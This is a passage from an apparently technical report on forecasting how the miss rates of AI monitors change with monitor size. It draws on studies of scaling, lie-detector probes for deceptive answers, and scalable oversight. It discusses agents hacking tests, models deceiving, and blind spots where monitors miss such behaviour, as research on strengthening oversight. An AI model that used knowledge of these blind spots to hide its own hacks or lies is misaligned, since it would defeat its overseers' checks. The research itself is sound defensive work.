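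Average accuracy was similar across seeds, except for two of the ten runs at the largest size. Agreement on individual answers was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two monitors of the same size could therefore have almost the same overall miss rate but miss different hacks. The miss rate on one narrow class of hacks probably varies more between seeds than the overall rate does.

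Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, also tested ten seeds at each of these sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten models did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The skill appeared suddenly and at a different point in training for each seed, though on average it appeared earlier in larger models.

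Baherwani and colleagues traced the change to the model's attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens it uses. When they copied the patterns from just after the jump into the version saved just before it, that version could do the task. In their artificial tasks, longer inputs made the right pattern harder to learn. This might matter for monitors, which often have to find a few relevant lines in a long transcript. But the tasks were simple, and all the Pythia models had fewer than 1 billion parameters.

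Results for somewhat larger models are mixed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model differed by only 0.5 points in average performance and by 1.6 points on a grammar test. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between 1.3-billion-parameter models, even when the models differed only in their starting values.

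It is also unclear whether seeds matter less as models grow. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models trained with different seeds became more alike late in training, while those of smaller models did not. But in another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, on turning English statements into questions, models with three layers all scored around 70%. With six layers, most scored 100%, but some learned a simpler rule that fitted the training questions equally well and scored 0%. A larger monitor might likewise apply a rule more consistently, whether or not the rule is right.

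When developers build a monitor by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on labelled examples, its accuracy can also vary with the random seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance of 18.22 in accuracy across five seeds on one language task. If the unit is squared percentage points, the standard deviation is about 4.3 points. Repeating the fine-tuning takes fairly little compute, but every repetition starts from the same pretrained model, so the spread between runs leaves out any differences that come from pretraining.

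### How changing odds produce a U-shaped average

In the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as Zhao and colleagues made the networks wider. But accuracy kept improving among the runs that scored above 50%. The average fell because fewer runs succeeded at the intermediate widths.

If failed runs score zero, the average is the probability of success times the average score of the successful runs. Here is how that could look for monitors:

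| Size | Chance of learning the skill | Catch rate if learned | Average catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| 2 | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| 3 | 90% | 90% | 81% |

Among monitors that learn to recognise these hacks, the larger ones do it better, but fewer monitors learn the skill at the second size than at the first. A developer who sees only the first two averages might therefore conclude that larger monitors are worse at it. Training several more monitors of the second size would show why the average fell, and one of them might be good enough to use.

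Chance differences between seeds probably don't explain most of the inverse scaling in the contest described earlier, because the organisers checked the tasks on several model families. They could more easily explain a dip in performance in a single family with one training run per size.

### A forecast in two parts

When outcomes form two clusters, the forecaster should estimate the probability that the next monitor acquires the skill and, separately, how well it will perform if it does. Suppose the present monitor misses 80% of a class of hacks, and the forecaster gives the next size a 70% chance of learning to recognise them, with a miss rate of 15% if it does and 80% if it doesn't. The expected miss rate is 34.5%, but the next monitor is unlikely to have a miss rate near that. Reporting the two possible outcomes and their probabilities is therefore more useful to the developer than reporting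 the average.

*Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) reports that six of eight runs with its best training method learned to solve the harder equations, and that those six had an average score of 0.83. With only eight runs, a 95% interval for the probability of success extends from about 35% to 97%.

A developer can train several monitors at each small size, estimate the probability that a training run succeeds, and extrapolate how that probability changes with size. Five failed runs at one size do not rule out success at that size, since this would happen 8% of the time even if each run had a 40% chance of success. The developer will probably train only one monitor at the target size, so even a perfect forecast of the probability would leave the outcome uncertain.

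### Sampling error in the miss rate

The choice of test cases adds another kind of chance variation. If a monitor misses a share $m$ of $n$ independently chosen hacks, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}$$

If a monitor misses 20% of 200 hacks, the standard error of its miss rate is 2.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors, or 5.5 points, either way, from 14.5% to 25.5%. Those 5.5 points exceed the 5-point margin used earlier to decide whether a gap has shrunk, so a developer with 200 cases may not know whether the forecast was right even after training the larger monitor.

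Suppose a monitor misses 20% of 200 hacks, and the next larger size misses 16% of a different 200. The standard error of the difference is 3.8 points, so the 4-point fall is about one standard error. Two equally good monitors would differ by at least this much about 30% of the time. The developer would need about 1,450 hacks for each monitor to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 20% to 16%.

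These calculations assume that the hacks are independent. Suppose instead that the 200 hacks come in groups of ten, with each group written for a single coding problem, and that verdicts within a group have a correlation of 0.3. The standard error then nearly doubles, and the 200 hacks give only as much precision as about 54 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for clustered data like this. Repeated verdicts on one hack are not independent either. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing test results, Miller found that accounting for such repeats can more than triple the standard error.

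The threshold also has sampling error. With only 200 harmless transcripts, a threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate depends on the two or three highest scores, so the true rate could easily be 2%. For a monitor with a $d$ of 2, that difference alone would lower the miss rate from 63% to 52%.

### Testing both sizes on the same hacks

The developer can reduce the sampling error by giving both monitors the same hacks. If a hack is hard for both, it raises both miss rates and does not affect the difference. Only the hacks that one monitor catches and the other misses matter. If $b$ is the number missed only by the smaller monitor and $c$ the number missed only by the larger, the standard error of the difference is

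$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

In the example, the smaller monitor misses 40 of the 200 hacks and the larger one 32. How much the shared test helps depends on how many hacks both of them miss:

| Missed by both | Only by the smaller | Only by the larger | Standard error | Fall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 34 | 26 | 3.9 points | 1.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 12 | 2.8 points | 1.4 |
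| 28 | 12 | 4 | 2.0 points | 2.0 |

In the first row, the monitors' misses are almost unrelated, so a shared test set is no better than separate ones. In the last row, the fall is borderline statistically significant. An exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives about an 8% chance that equally good monitors would differ this much.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how much this helps in practice by comparing many pairs of language models. On most tests, the standard error of a paired difference was about the same as that of a single model's score. For the monitors here, that would be 2.8 points, as in the middle row, so 200 shared hacks would usually still be too few to confirm a 4-point fall.

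Wang also found that much of the remaining error usually came from models answering the same question differently across attempts. Averaging over repeated answers reduces this error. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models had to differ by 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing, by 8 with pairing, and by 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging. These results come from tests that score whether answers are correct, and they may not hold for monitors.

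A paired test compares only the two monitors that the developer happened to train. Wang tested pairs of models that differed only in their training seed, and on one question-answering test, more pairs differed significantly than would be expected from chance in the test questions. If a monitor's miss rate has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across seeds, the difference between one monitor of each size has a standard error of 5.7 points from seeds alone, however many hacks the developer tests them on. Averaging over three monitors of each size would reduce this to 3.3 points.

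### Failures too rare to appear in a test

If a monitor catches all 200 hacks in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would mean about 150 misses in 10,000 hacks. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast failures like these from a test in which none occurred.

For each query in the test, they estimate the probability $p$ that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour, which can be above zero even if the behaviour never appears. They convert it into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. If $\psi_n$ is the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$ they expect

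$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\psi_n + b$$

The method fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line to larger $n$. Suppose the fitted line gives the riskiest query in 100 a probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 a probability of one in 10,000. The line then predicts a probability of about 0.2% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

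Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, using generated queries seeking dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries. Since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one, which matters because an underestimate gives false reassurance.

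The extrapolations covered at most three orders of magnitude, and the test queries came from the same source as the later queries. That would no longer be true if people adapted their queries to get past a model's defences. The forecast also relies on only ten scores, which makes it sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test.

If a monitor's verdict varies from run to run, a developer could apply the method by estimating each hack's chance of getting through and forecasting the highest chance among many more hacks. The forecast would apply only to more usage of the same monitor, because a larger monitor would have a different chance of missing each hack, and the fitted line doesn't show how those chances would change.

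*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model's chance of failing a problem on every attempt falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but that a few very hard problems can make the average failure rate across problems fall much more slowly. Suppose that on each run a monitor has a 50% chance of catching each hack in one group and a 1% chance of catching each hack in a second group of the same size. After ten runs, it will have missed about 0.1% of the first group and 90% of the second. Repeated runs also add false alarms.

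To forecast rare misses at a larger size, the developer would have to fit the line separately for monitors of several sizes and then extrapolate $a$ and $b$ as well. Jones and colleagues did not test this second extrapolation. The estimates of $a$ and $b$ would also vary by chance, because each line would be fit to only ten scores.

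## Why a gap can persist while the average improves

A monitor's miss rate usually combines several kinds of failure, and only some of them may become less common in larger monitors. While those make up most of the total, the overall miss rate falls steadily, and a curve fitted to it tends to overestimate how far the rate will fall at larger scale.

### Two failures in one miss rate

Let $N$ be a monitor's size relative to the smallest monitor in its family, and suppose the miss rate is

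$$M(N) = 0.30\,N^{-0.5} + 0.05$$

The first term covers hacks that are hard to follow, which the monitor misses half as often each time its size quadruples. The second covers hacks that leave no evidence in the transcript, so size makes no difference. The developer has monitors of sizes 1, 4 and 16 and sees only their total miss rates. Fitting a power law to the logarithms of those three rates gives about $0.345\,N^{-0.37}$.

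| Size | Hard to follow | No evidence | True miss rate | Fitted power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 35% | 34.5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% | 20% | 20.6% |
| 16 | 7.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 12.3% |
| 256 | 1.9% | 5% | 6.9% | 4.4% |
| 4,096 | 0.5% | 5% | 5.5% | 1.6% |

The fit is within 0.6 points of all three existing results, which is less than the sampling error in a test of 1,000 hacks. But at size 4,096, the monitor misses about three and a half times as many hacks as predicted. A developer with a target of 4% would expect to reach it with a monitor about 330 times the size of the smallest, but no monitor would reach it at any size.

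A power law plus a constant has the right form for this example, so fitting one to exact measurements would recover the 5%. But the estimated constant, like the one in loss curves, is very sensitive to chance error. If the third monitor's measured miss rate were 12% instead of 12.5%, the estimate would be 2.9%, and at 13% it would be 6.9%.

### Why the slope flattens

The same thing happens with any number of failure types, as long as each follows its own power law. Write the miss rate as

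$$M(N) = \sum_i a_i N^{-b_i}$$

where every $a_i$ is positive and $b_i$ is the rate at which type $i$ shrinks. Let $w_i = a_i N^{-b_i}/M$ be the share of the current misses that belong to type $i$. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the curve at size $N$ falls with a slope of

$$b(N) = \sum_i w_i b_i$$

so the local slope is an average of the separate rates, weighted by how many misses each type still causes. As the monitor grows, types that shrink faster than average lose share to the others. Each share changes by $-w_i(b_i - b)$ per unit of $\ln N$, and putting this into the formula for $b$ gives

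$$\frac{db}{d\ln N} = -\sum_i w_i (b_i - b)^2$$

The sum on the right is the variance of the rates, which is never negative. The local slope therefore never gets steeper, and it approaches the rate of the slowest type. In the example, $b$ is 0.43 at size 1, 0.30 at size 16, 0.14 at size 256 and 0.04 at size 4,096. The fitted value of 0.37 describes the first three monitors reasonably well but none of the later ones.

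*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proves this variance formula for quantities that grow with size, where the local exponent rises towards that of the fastest-growing part. It also proves that a power law fitted to such a sum by least squares on the logarithms is too low at every size beyond the data. That proof also covers falling quantities, because the exponents may be negative.

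If one part grows with size, the total can fall at first and then rise. Replacing the constant 0.05 in the example with $0.05\,N^{0.1}$ gives a miss rate of 14% at size 16, 11% at size 256 and 12% at size 4,096.

The result fails if a part does not follow a power law. Larger monitors might suddenly learn to catch the second type of hack, as language models suddenly learned some of the tasks described earlier. The miss rate at size 256 would then be 1.9%, and the fitted 4.4% would be too pessimistic. The formula gives a reason to expect forecasts to be too optimistic, but they could also be too pessimistic.

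### A separate curve for each failure type

The developer can avoid much of this problem by sorting the misses by type and fitting each type separately. In the example, the first type falls from 30% to 15% to 7.5%, and the second stays at 5%. Extending the two curves and adding the results gives the correct 6.9% and 5.5%. The developer also learns which failure will remain and can start on a remedy, such as giving the monitor records from the host machine.

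The total also shows the problem, but only weakly. In the example, its slope falls from 0.40 between the first two monitors to 0.34 between the last two. With separate test sets, the developer would need about 12,000 hacks per monitor for this difference to reach two standard errors. Sorting the misses by type reveals the problem with far fewer hacks. With 1,000 hacks, the second type causes about 50 misses at each size, whereas a type that shrank like the first would go from 50 to about 13.

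Even with separate curves, the 95% interval for the second type's rate of decline runs from about -0.14 to 0.14 if there are about 50 misses at each size. A rate of 0.14 would bring this type down to 2.3% at size 256. The developer could be confident that the second type shrinks more slowly than the first, but not that it will never shrink.

Sorting also leaves less data for each curve. If the developer splits 1,000 hacks into ten equal types, a monitor that misses 5% of one type misses only about five hacks, too few to fit a curve. A few types defined by the likely cause of the miss are more useful than many narrow ones. To avoid the sorting problem in Wu and Lo's study, the developer should define the types without looking at how their miss rates change with model size, or define them on one half of the hacks and fit the curves on the other.

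### Which gaps narrow and which widen

Researchers have compared how quickly language models improve on different kinds of text, which gives some idea of how often the parts of an average diverge. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, divide the error on one kind of text by the error on a reference kind and fit the ratio to training compute $C$:

$$G(C) = \frac{E_{\text{other}}}{E_{\text{reference}}} = \gamma\, C^{\Delta\beta}$$

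Here $\gamma$ describes the initial disparity, and $\Delta\beta$ is the reference's rate of improvement minus the other's. The gap narrows in relative terms if $\Delta\beta$ is negative and widens if it is positive. Held and colleagues trained 255 models on three datasets, using $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations each.

The gaps narrowed on MMLU exam questions. For models trained on openly licensed text, the loss on humanities questions was 29% higher than on science and technology questions at the smallest budget, but less than 5% higher at the largest. For models trained on filtered web text, the gap narrowed only from 21% to 12%.

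Models improved on all the regional varieties of written English, but at different rates. With each tenfold increase in compute, the gap with American English narrowed by 0.3% to 0.5% for Canadian English, barely changed for Singaporean English, and widened by 0.5% to 0.9% for Sri Lankan English. The ranking of the varieties could also change with scale. On the openly licensed text, the smallest models did slightly better on Nigerian English than on Singaporean English. At $10^{20}$ operations, models did about 5% worse on Nigerian English than on American English, but only 2% worse on Singaporean English. A developer who ranks blind spots by the small monitor's miss rates may likewise fix the wrong one first.

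Varieties with more English speakers online improved faster, with a correlation above 0.8 across ten varieties. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) found that a region's results followed a scaling curve more closely when its large cities appeared more often in the training text. If these patterns carry over to monitors, they will improve more slowly on hacks that resemble little of their training text. But both findings are correlations across a small number of places, and a rare kind of hack may still resemble common text in the ways that matter.

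Held and colleagues also increased model size and training data separately. Increasing model size with the amount of data fixed changed the gaps between varieties. Giving a 40-million-parameter model more data improved its performance on all the varieties but left the gaps almost unchanged. Training a small monitor for longer might therefore miss gaps that change with model size, although Du and colleagues' results suggested it as a low-compute way to look for a change.

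The ratio between two miss rates can be misleading because it can rise while the monitor improves on both classes. If the miss rate falls from 20% to 5% on ordinary hacks and from 30% to 12% on accepted ones, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 2.4, but the difference falls from 10 points to 7. The monitoring gap on accepted hacks, which is measured against a fixed target, shrinks by 18 points. The developer should therefore use the relative slope to find classes that lag, but forecast each class's miss rate directly. The study also used very small models, and its results for English varieties concern only loss on text.

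*Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) reports that larger open models scored better overall on a safety test of how well they protect different demographic groups, but the gap between groups widened. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that protects almost nobody can't have a large gap. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models, protected people well overall and had a small gap, so differences in training may matter more than size.

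### How much work it takes to correct a failure

If one type of failure will not shrink by itself, the developer can train the monitor on the cases it misses, though the effort this takes may also change with the monitor's size. Canale measured something similar for language models in general, but the measurements cover the effort needed to correct a model's own behaviour, not how accurately a monitor detects another model's.

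Canale preregistered the study and used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Training adjusted only a small set of weights added to each model. For each type of behaviour, Canale measured the training compute needed to bring the rate of bad answers below a fixed target, then fitted a power law relating that compute to model size. Compute per training example is proportional to model size, so an exponent of 1 means that models of all sizes need the same number of examples, and an exponent below 1 means that larger models need fewer.

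| Behaviour | Rate before correction, smallest to largest model | Exponent of the effort | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing false answers | 53% to 12% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Choosing risky answers, such as seeking power | Between 37% and 48% throughout | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view (sycophancy) | 61% to 96% | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |

Under the registered rule, the effort needed to correct the first two behaviours grew more slowly than model size, and the result for sycophancy was undetermined. The exponent for risky answers was 0.48, so the largest model, which was 144 times the size of the smallest, took about 11 times as much compute to correct.

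The table also shows why these exponents can't replace measured miss rates. Sycophancy became much more common in larger models, but the effort needed to correct it probably grew no faster than model size. A monitor's blind spot could likewise get worse in larger versions and still take few examples to fix.

For the first two behaviours, the local exponents rose towards the top of the range. Canale's estimates at 72 billion parameters are 1.15 for false answers and 0.99 for risky ones, both with wide intervals. The variance formula predicts this rise for a mixture, but other causes could produce the same curve. The estimates come from an exploratory analysis outside the registered plan, but they suggest that an advantage measured across the whole range may have mostly disappeared among the largest models.

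The sycophancy results looked even more alarming at first, because the single registered run at 72 billion parameters needed far more training than the smaller models. This raised the local exponent between the two largest sizes to 4.1. Canale then trained two more models at 72 billion parameters, and both reached the target as quickly as the smaller ones, so the apparent jump came from one random seed.

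The good result for false answers is partly due to the models' initial rates. Before training, the largest model gave false answers only 12% of the time, close to the target of 10%. When Canale instead measured how much training it took to halve each model's initial rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 for the registered target, measured in the same way, to 0.57, and its interval no longer excluded 1. A repeat with Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters gave the same two classifications, but the one for risky answers depended on the smallest model. All the questions offered two choices, so some of the training may have taught the models the format.

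Canale also planted a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase set off. Safety training that included the trigger removed the behaviour at all five model sizes with 128 to 256 examples, but without the trigger the behaviour survived 4,096 examples at four of them. The set-up was artificial, and the corrective training could not change the weights that held the behaviour. For monitors, the result suggests that retraining works best on blind spots the developer has already identified.

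### Flaws that a model recognises but does not report

A monitor can miss a hack because it does not recognise the hack, or because it recognises a problem but does not report it. Larger monitors might get better at recognising hacks without closing the gap between recognising and reporting. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) looked for such a gap in early OpenAI models.

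The researchers trained five language models to summarise passages, estimate whether a summary had a flaw, and write a critique of it. People found the larger models' critiques more helpful. To compare recognising flaws with reporting them, the researchers had a model write two summaries and chose between them in two ways. The first used the model's estimate of whether each summary had a flaw. The second used its critiques, with people judging whether each described a real and serious problem.

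The first method chose better summaries, and its advantage stayed about the same at every scale. This suggests that the models' estimates contained information about flaws that their critiques left out. The estimates also did better on logic puzzles, but the critiques did better on addition and a reading test. On most of these artificial tasks, the gap may have shrunk as models grew.

For a monitor, a constant gap would act like the 5% in the worked example. If its scores catch 70%, 80% and 90% of hacks at three sizes, but its written reports always catch 15 percentage points fewer, the reports catch 55%, 65% and 75%. Even if the scores caught every hack, the reports would still miss 15%. A developer who relies on written reports should therefore forecast their catch rate separately from that of the scores.

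Saunders and colleagues point out that the people who judged the summaries missed flaws, which weakens the study's measure. These judges criticised 54% of the models' summaries without help and 78% when they could see critiques written by a model. A model's estimate might also rely on clues such as writing style, in which case there may be no specific flaw for it to report. The five models had different pretraining data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The models also learned to write critiques by imitating people, and monitors trained in other ways may behave differently.

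### Errors that capable models share

A developer may respond to a persistent blind spot by adding a second monitor from another model family. This works best if the two monitors miss different hacks, but *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes.

Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the researchers subtract the agreement expected by chance:

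$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. The researchers' version also accounts for the probability each model assigns to each answer.

Higher similarity between monitors can cancel out the benefit of better accuracy. If two small monitors each miss 20% of hacks independently, 4% of hacks get past both. If two larger monitors each miss 10% but have a $\kappa$ of 0.5 on the hacks, 5.5% get past both, even though each larger monitor's miss rate is half that of a small one.

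Goel and colleagues measured how similar 130 models were on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They compared each model with about equally accurate models from other developers, and similarity rose clearly with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Errors in the answer key might explain part of it, since the best models would all be marked wrong on the same questions.

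They also found that, after controlling for accuracy, models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge accepted 71% of the answers from the 7-billion-parameter version and 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model. A monitor may therefore be too lenient with a model from its own family.

The evidence is correlational and comes from exam questions. The researchers note that nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable. Shared errors probably matter most when the agent itself cannot detect what is wrong with its work. They may matter less when an agent openly rewrites the tests, because a similar model could recognise that as a hack. The developer can check by measuring how many hacks both monitors miss at each size and forecasting that number directly.

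### The monitored model grows too

Most forecasts hold the test cases fixed, but by the time the larger monitor is ready, it may have to judge a larger agent whose hacks are harder to detect. The monitor can then improve on every old case and still miss as many hacks as before.

Take the earlier monitor with a $d$ of 1.9, which misses 40% of hacks at a 5% false alarm rate. Suppose that each doubling of the monitor's size adds 0.25 to $d$ and each doubling of the agent's size subtracts some amount. After both have doubled twice, the results are:

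| Effect on $d$ of doubling the agent | New $d$ | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 22% |
| −0.15 | 2.1 | 32% |
| −0.30 | 1.8 | 44% |

The larger monitor is equally good in all three cases, but with the 5-point margin used earlier, the gap shrinks in the first two and persists in the third.

Saunders and colleagues saw both trends in model-written summaries. The share of summaries in which people found no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the strongest. The larger models were still better at criticising their own work, so their critiques improved faster than their summaries became harder to criticise. A larger model is not always harder to monitor. Canale cites a preprint in which lie detectors missed less deception as the monitored models grew.

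Monitoring looks less likely to succeed when the monitored model becomes more capable than its monitor. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent, and gives both an Elo score, the rating used in chess. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent should score about 9%. When the overseer was 400 points below its opponent in general ability, it succeeded 51.7% of the time in debates but only 10.0% of the time when it had to find a backdoor in code. These rates were lower against stronger opponents, even with the same gap.

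In this framework, skill at a game rises with general ability only within a range. A model below that range cannot play the game at all, and one above it gains nothing from extra ability. A monitor that has reached the upper limit would therefore not improve with size, even if the agent kept getting better at hiding hacks. But the framework's four games all have clear winners, and they differ so much that it is hard to say which, if any, resembles reading an agent's transcript.

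The written reasoning that some monitors read may also change between models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6's, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*.

To account for the agent's growth in a forecast, the developer can test every existing monitor on hacks by agents of several sizes. Varying one size while holding the other fixed shows how much a larger monitor improves detection and how much a larger agent reduces it. The agents should attempt the same tasks, because larger agents may otherwise receive harder ones. Even then, a forecast for the next agent requires extrapolating over both monitor size and agent size, and a new training method could change how the agent's hacks look even if its size stays the same.

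## What monitors of different sizes have shown

Most of the results so far come from models that answered exam questions or solved puzzles, but researchers have also tested monitors directly. Some built lie detectors, which read the monitored model's activations, and others prompted language models to judge text. The lie detectors allow a better comparison of sizes because researchers built them the same way for several models of one family, whereas studies of prompted monitors mostly compare models from different families.

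### Lie detectors from 1 to 405 billion parameters

For *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI built lie detectors for five Llama models (1 to 405 billion parameters) and six Qwen3 models (0.6 to 32 billion). Each detector is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations at the model's middle layer and turns it into a probability that the answer is a lie.

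The detectors were trained on about 3,000 labelled answers from DolusChat, a collection of questions that each come with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, an AI system knows that new irrigation equipment has raised a farm's efficiency by 10%, not the 40% the manufacturer promised. The truthful answer gives the 10% figure, and the deceptive one claims almost 50%.

The researchers then used each detector to help train the model it monitored. A simulated careful reviewer judged the answers that the detector flagged, and a simulated careless reviewer judged the rest. The careless reviewer preferred a lie to the truth about 73% of the time, compared with about 12% for the careful reviewer. A reward model learned to predict these preferences, and the researchers used its predictions as the reward for further training the language model.

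Nobody could have predicted the effect of size, because it could help or hurt. Larger models might give better detectors, but a larger reward model might also learn the careless reviewer's preference for undetected lies more accurately, and a larger language model might exploit that preference better.

When the researchers set the detector to catch 99% of lies during training, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. But the decline is slow. A power law through these two points falls by about 10% with each doubling of model size, so reaching 7% would take a model about 110 times as large as the largest.

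### What the falling rate measures

Undetected deception is the share of all the trained model's answers that are deceptive and escape the detector. The 14% is therefore not a miss rate, which would be the share of deceptive answers that escape. Undetected deception can also fall without any improvement in the detector. If a model lies in 40% of its answers and the detector misses 85% of the lies, undetected deception is 34%. If a larger model lies in 16.5% of its answers and the detector still misses 85% of the lies, undetected deception is 14%.

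Something like this probably explains much of the result. To compare the trained models, Hollinsworth and colleagues counted a lie as detected only if the detector gave it a probability above 99.9%. Few of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's lies met that standard, so nearly all of its lying counted as undetected. Larger models also lied less before any of this training. Around 80% of the smallest models' answers were deceptive, compared with below 20% for the largest, partly because small models tend to make things up.

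Hollinsworth and colleagues used a regression to separate the influences on the final rate. In most of their experiments, the model's undetected deception before reinforcement learning and the reward model's preference for undetected lies had effects of similar strength. Larger reward models preferred such lies more strongly when the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer, but larger language models started out more honest, which offset this. As the researchers point out, the regression shows only associations, and an unmeasured effect of model size could explain all of them.

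The detector and the monitored model therefore grow together in this study. Because each detector reads the model it is judging, the results do not show how well a larger detector would work on the same monitored model, which is what a developer running a separate monitor needs to know. The study instead measures whether this form of oversight gets weaker as models grow, which also matters.

For the Llama models, the downward trend is fairly reliable when the detector caught at least 80% of lies during training. It was statistically significant even without the 405-billion-parameter model, which the researchers trained only once. At lower detection rates, the trend was significant only with that run included. For Qwen3, the trend was clear at detection rates of 90% and 99%, but not at 70% or below.

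Chance variation in the test questions cannot explain the Llama result. With 200 questions, the standard error is about 3.4 points for a rate of 34% and 2.5 points for 14%, so the fall of 20 points is almost five times the standard error of the difference. But the Llama models come from releases 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, which may differ in training as well as size.

How deception is measured may affect the results more than chance does. GPT-4o judged which answers were deceptive, and it agreed with a person on 86% of a sample of 50. It classed 57.5% of one trained model's answers as deceptive with an older prompt, and 74% of the same answers with the prompt the researchers adopted. A person who reviewed the disagreements mostly agreed with the newer prompt's classifications. On the models before training, results from the two prompts agreed at the smallest and largest sizes and differed somewhat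 in between. Changing the judge could therefore change the shape of a scaling curve as well as its level.

### A back-test of the detectors

Hollinsworth and colleagues give exact undetected deception rates for only the smallest and largest Llama models, which is too little data for a back-test. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), which introduced the method Hollinsworth and colleagues use, reports detector scores of 0.981 for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 0.989 for 3 billion, 0.993 for 8 billion and 0.995 for 70 billion. These scores appear to be AUCs.

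A forecaster with only the first three models could have predicted the fourth in several ways. Under the normal model used earlier, an AUC converts to $d$ by

$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

The four detectors have a $d$ of about 2.93, 3.24, 3.48 and 3.64. One forecast extends a straight line fitted to $d$ against the logarithm of size. Another fits a power law to the gap between the AUC and 1, and a third adds a constant to that power law. The table also gives each forecast as a miss rate at a 1% false alarm rate.

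| Forecast for 70 billion parameters | AUC | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in $d$ | 0.9979 | 4% |
| Power law | 0.9975 | 5% |
| Power law plus a constant | 0.9969 | 6% |
| Published result | 0.995 | 9% |

All three forecasts correctly predict an improvement but overestimate it. The power law predicts that the AUC will fall short of 1 by 0.0025, but the actual shortfall is twice that. The straight line predicts a gain in $d$ of 0.57 over the 8-billion-parameter model, but the actual gain is 0.17.

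The error is large enough to change the conclusion. The 8-billion-parameter detector has a miss rate of about 12.5%, so with the 5-point margin used earlier, all three forecasts predict that the gap will shrink. The miss rate actually falls by about 3 points, so the gap counts as persisting. The published scores are rounded, but the fall is below 5 points whatever the unrounded scores are.

Either a few mislabelled answers or a class of lies that monitors of every size miss would produce this pattern, in which progress slows sooner than the small models' results suggest. But this is one back-test on one model family, with a single score at each size, and the conversion to miss rates relies on the normal model holding far out in the tails. The result is best treated as an example of how three good-looking points can mislead over a ninefold increase in size.

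Cundy and Gleave also trained language models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters using their detectors. The results varied too much for them to draw firm conclusions about the effect of size. The later study found a trend over a much wider range of sizes, though it also changed the training method. A developer with three monitors of similar size might likewise miss a real trend because of noise.

### A blind spot behind a rising average

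The detectors hardly detect one class of lies, though their overall scores don't show this. For one set of experiments, Hollinsworth and colleagues had the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models write their own truthful and deceptive answers. They usually told the models to deceive, but the models sometimes did so without being told. The detectors separated the instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly but did little better than guessing on the uninstructed ones.

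| Measure | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on all lies | 0.94 | 0.98 |
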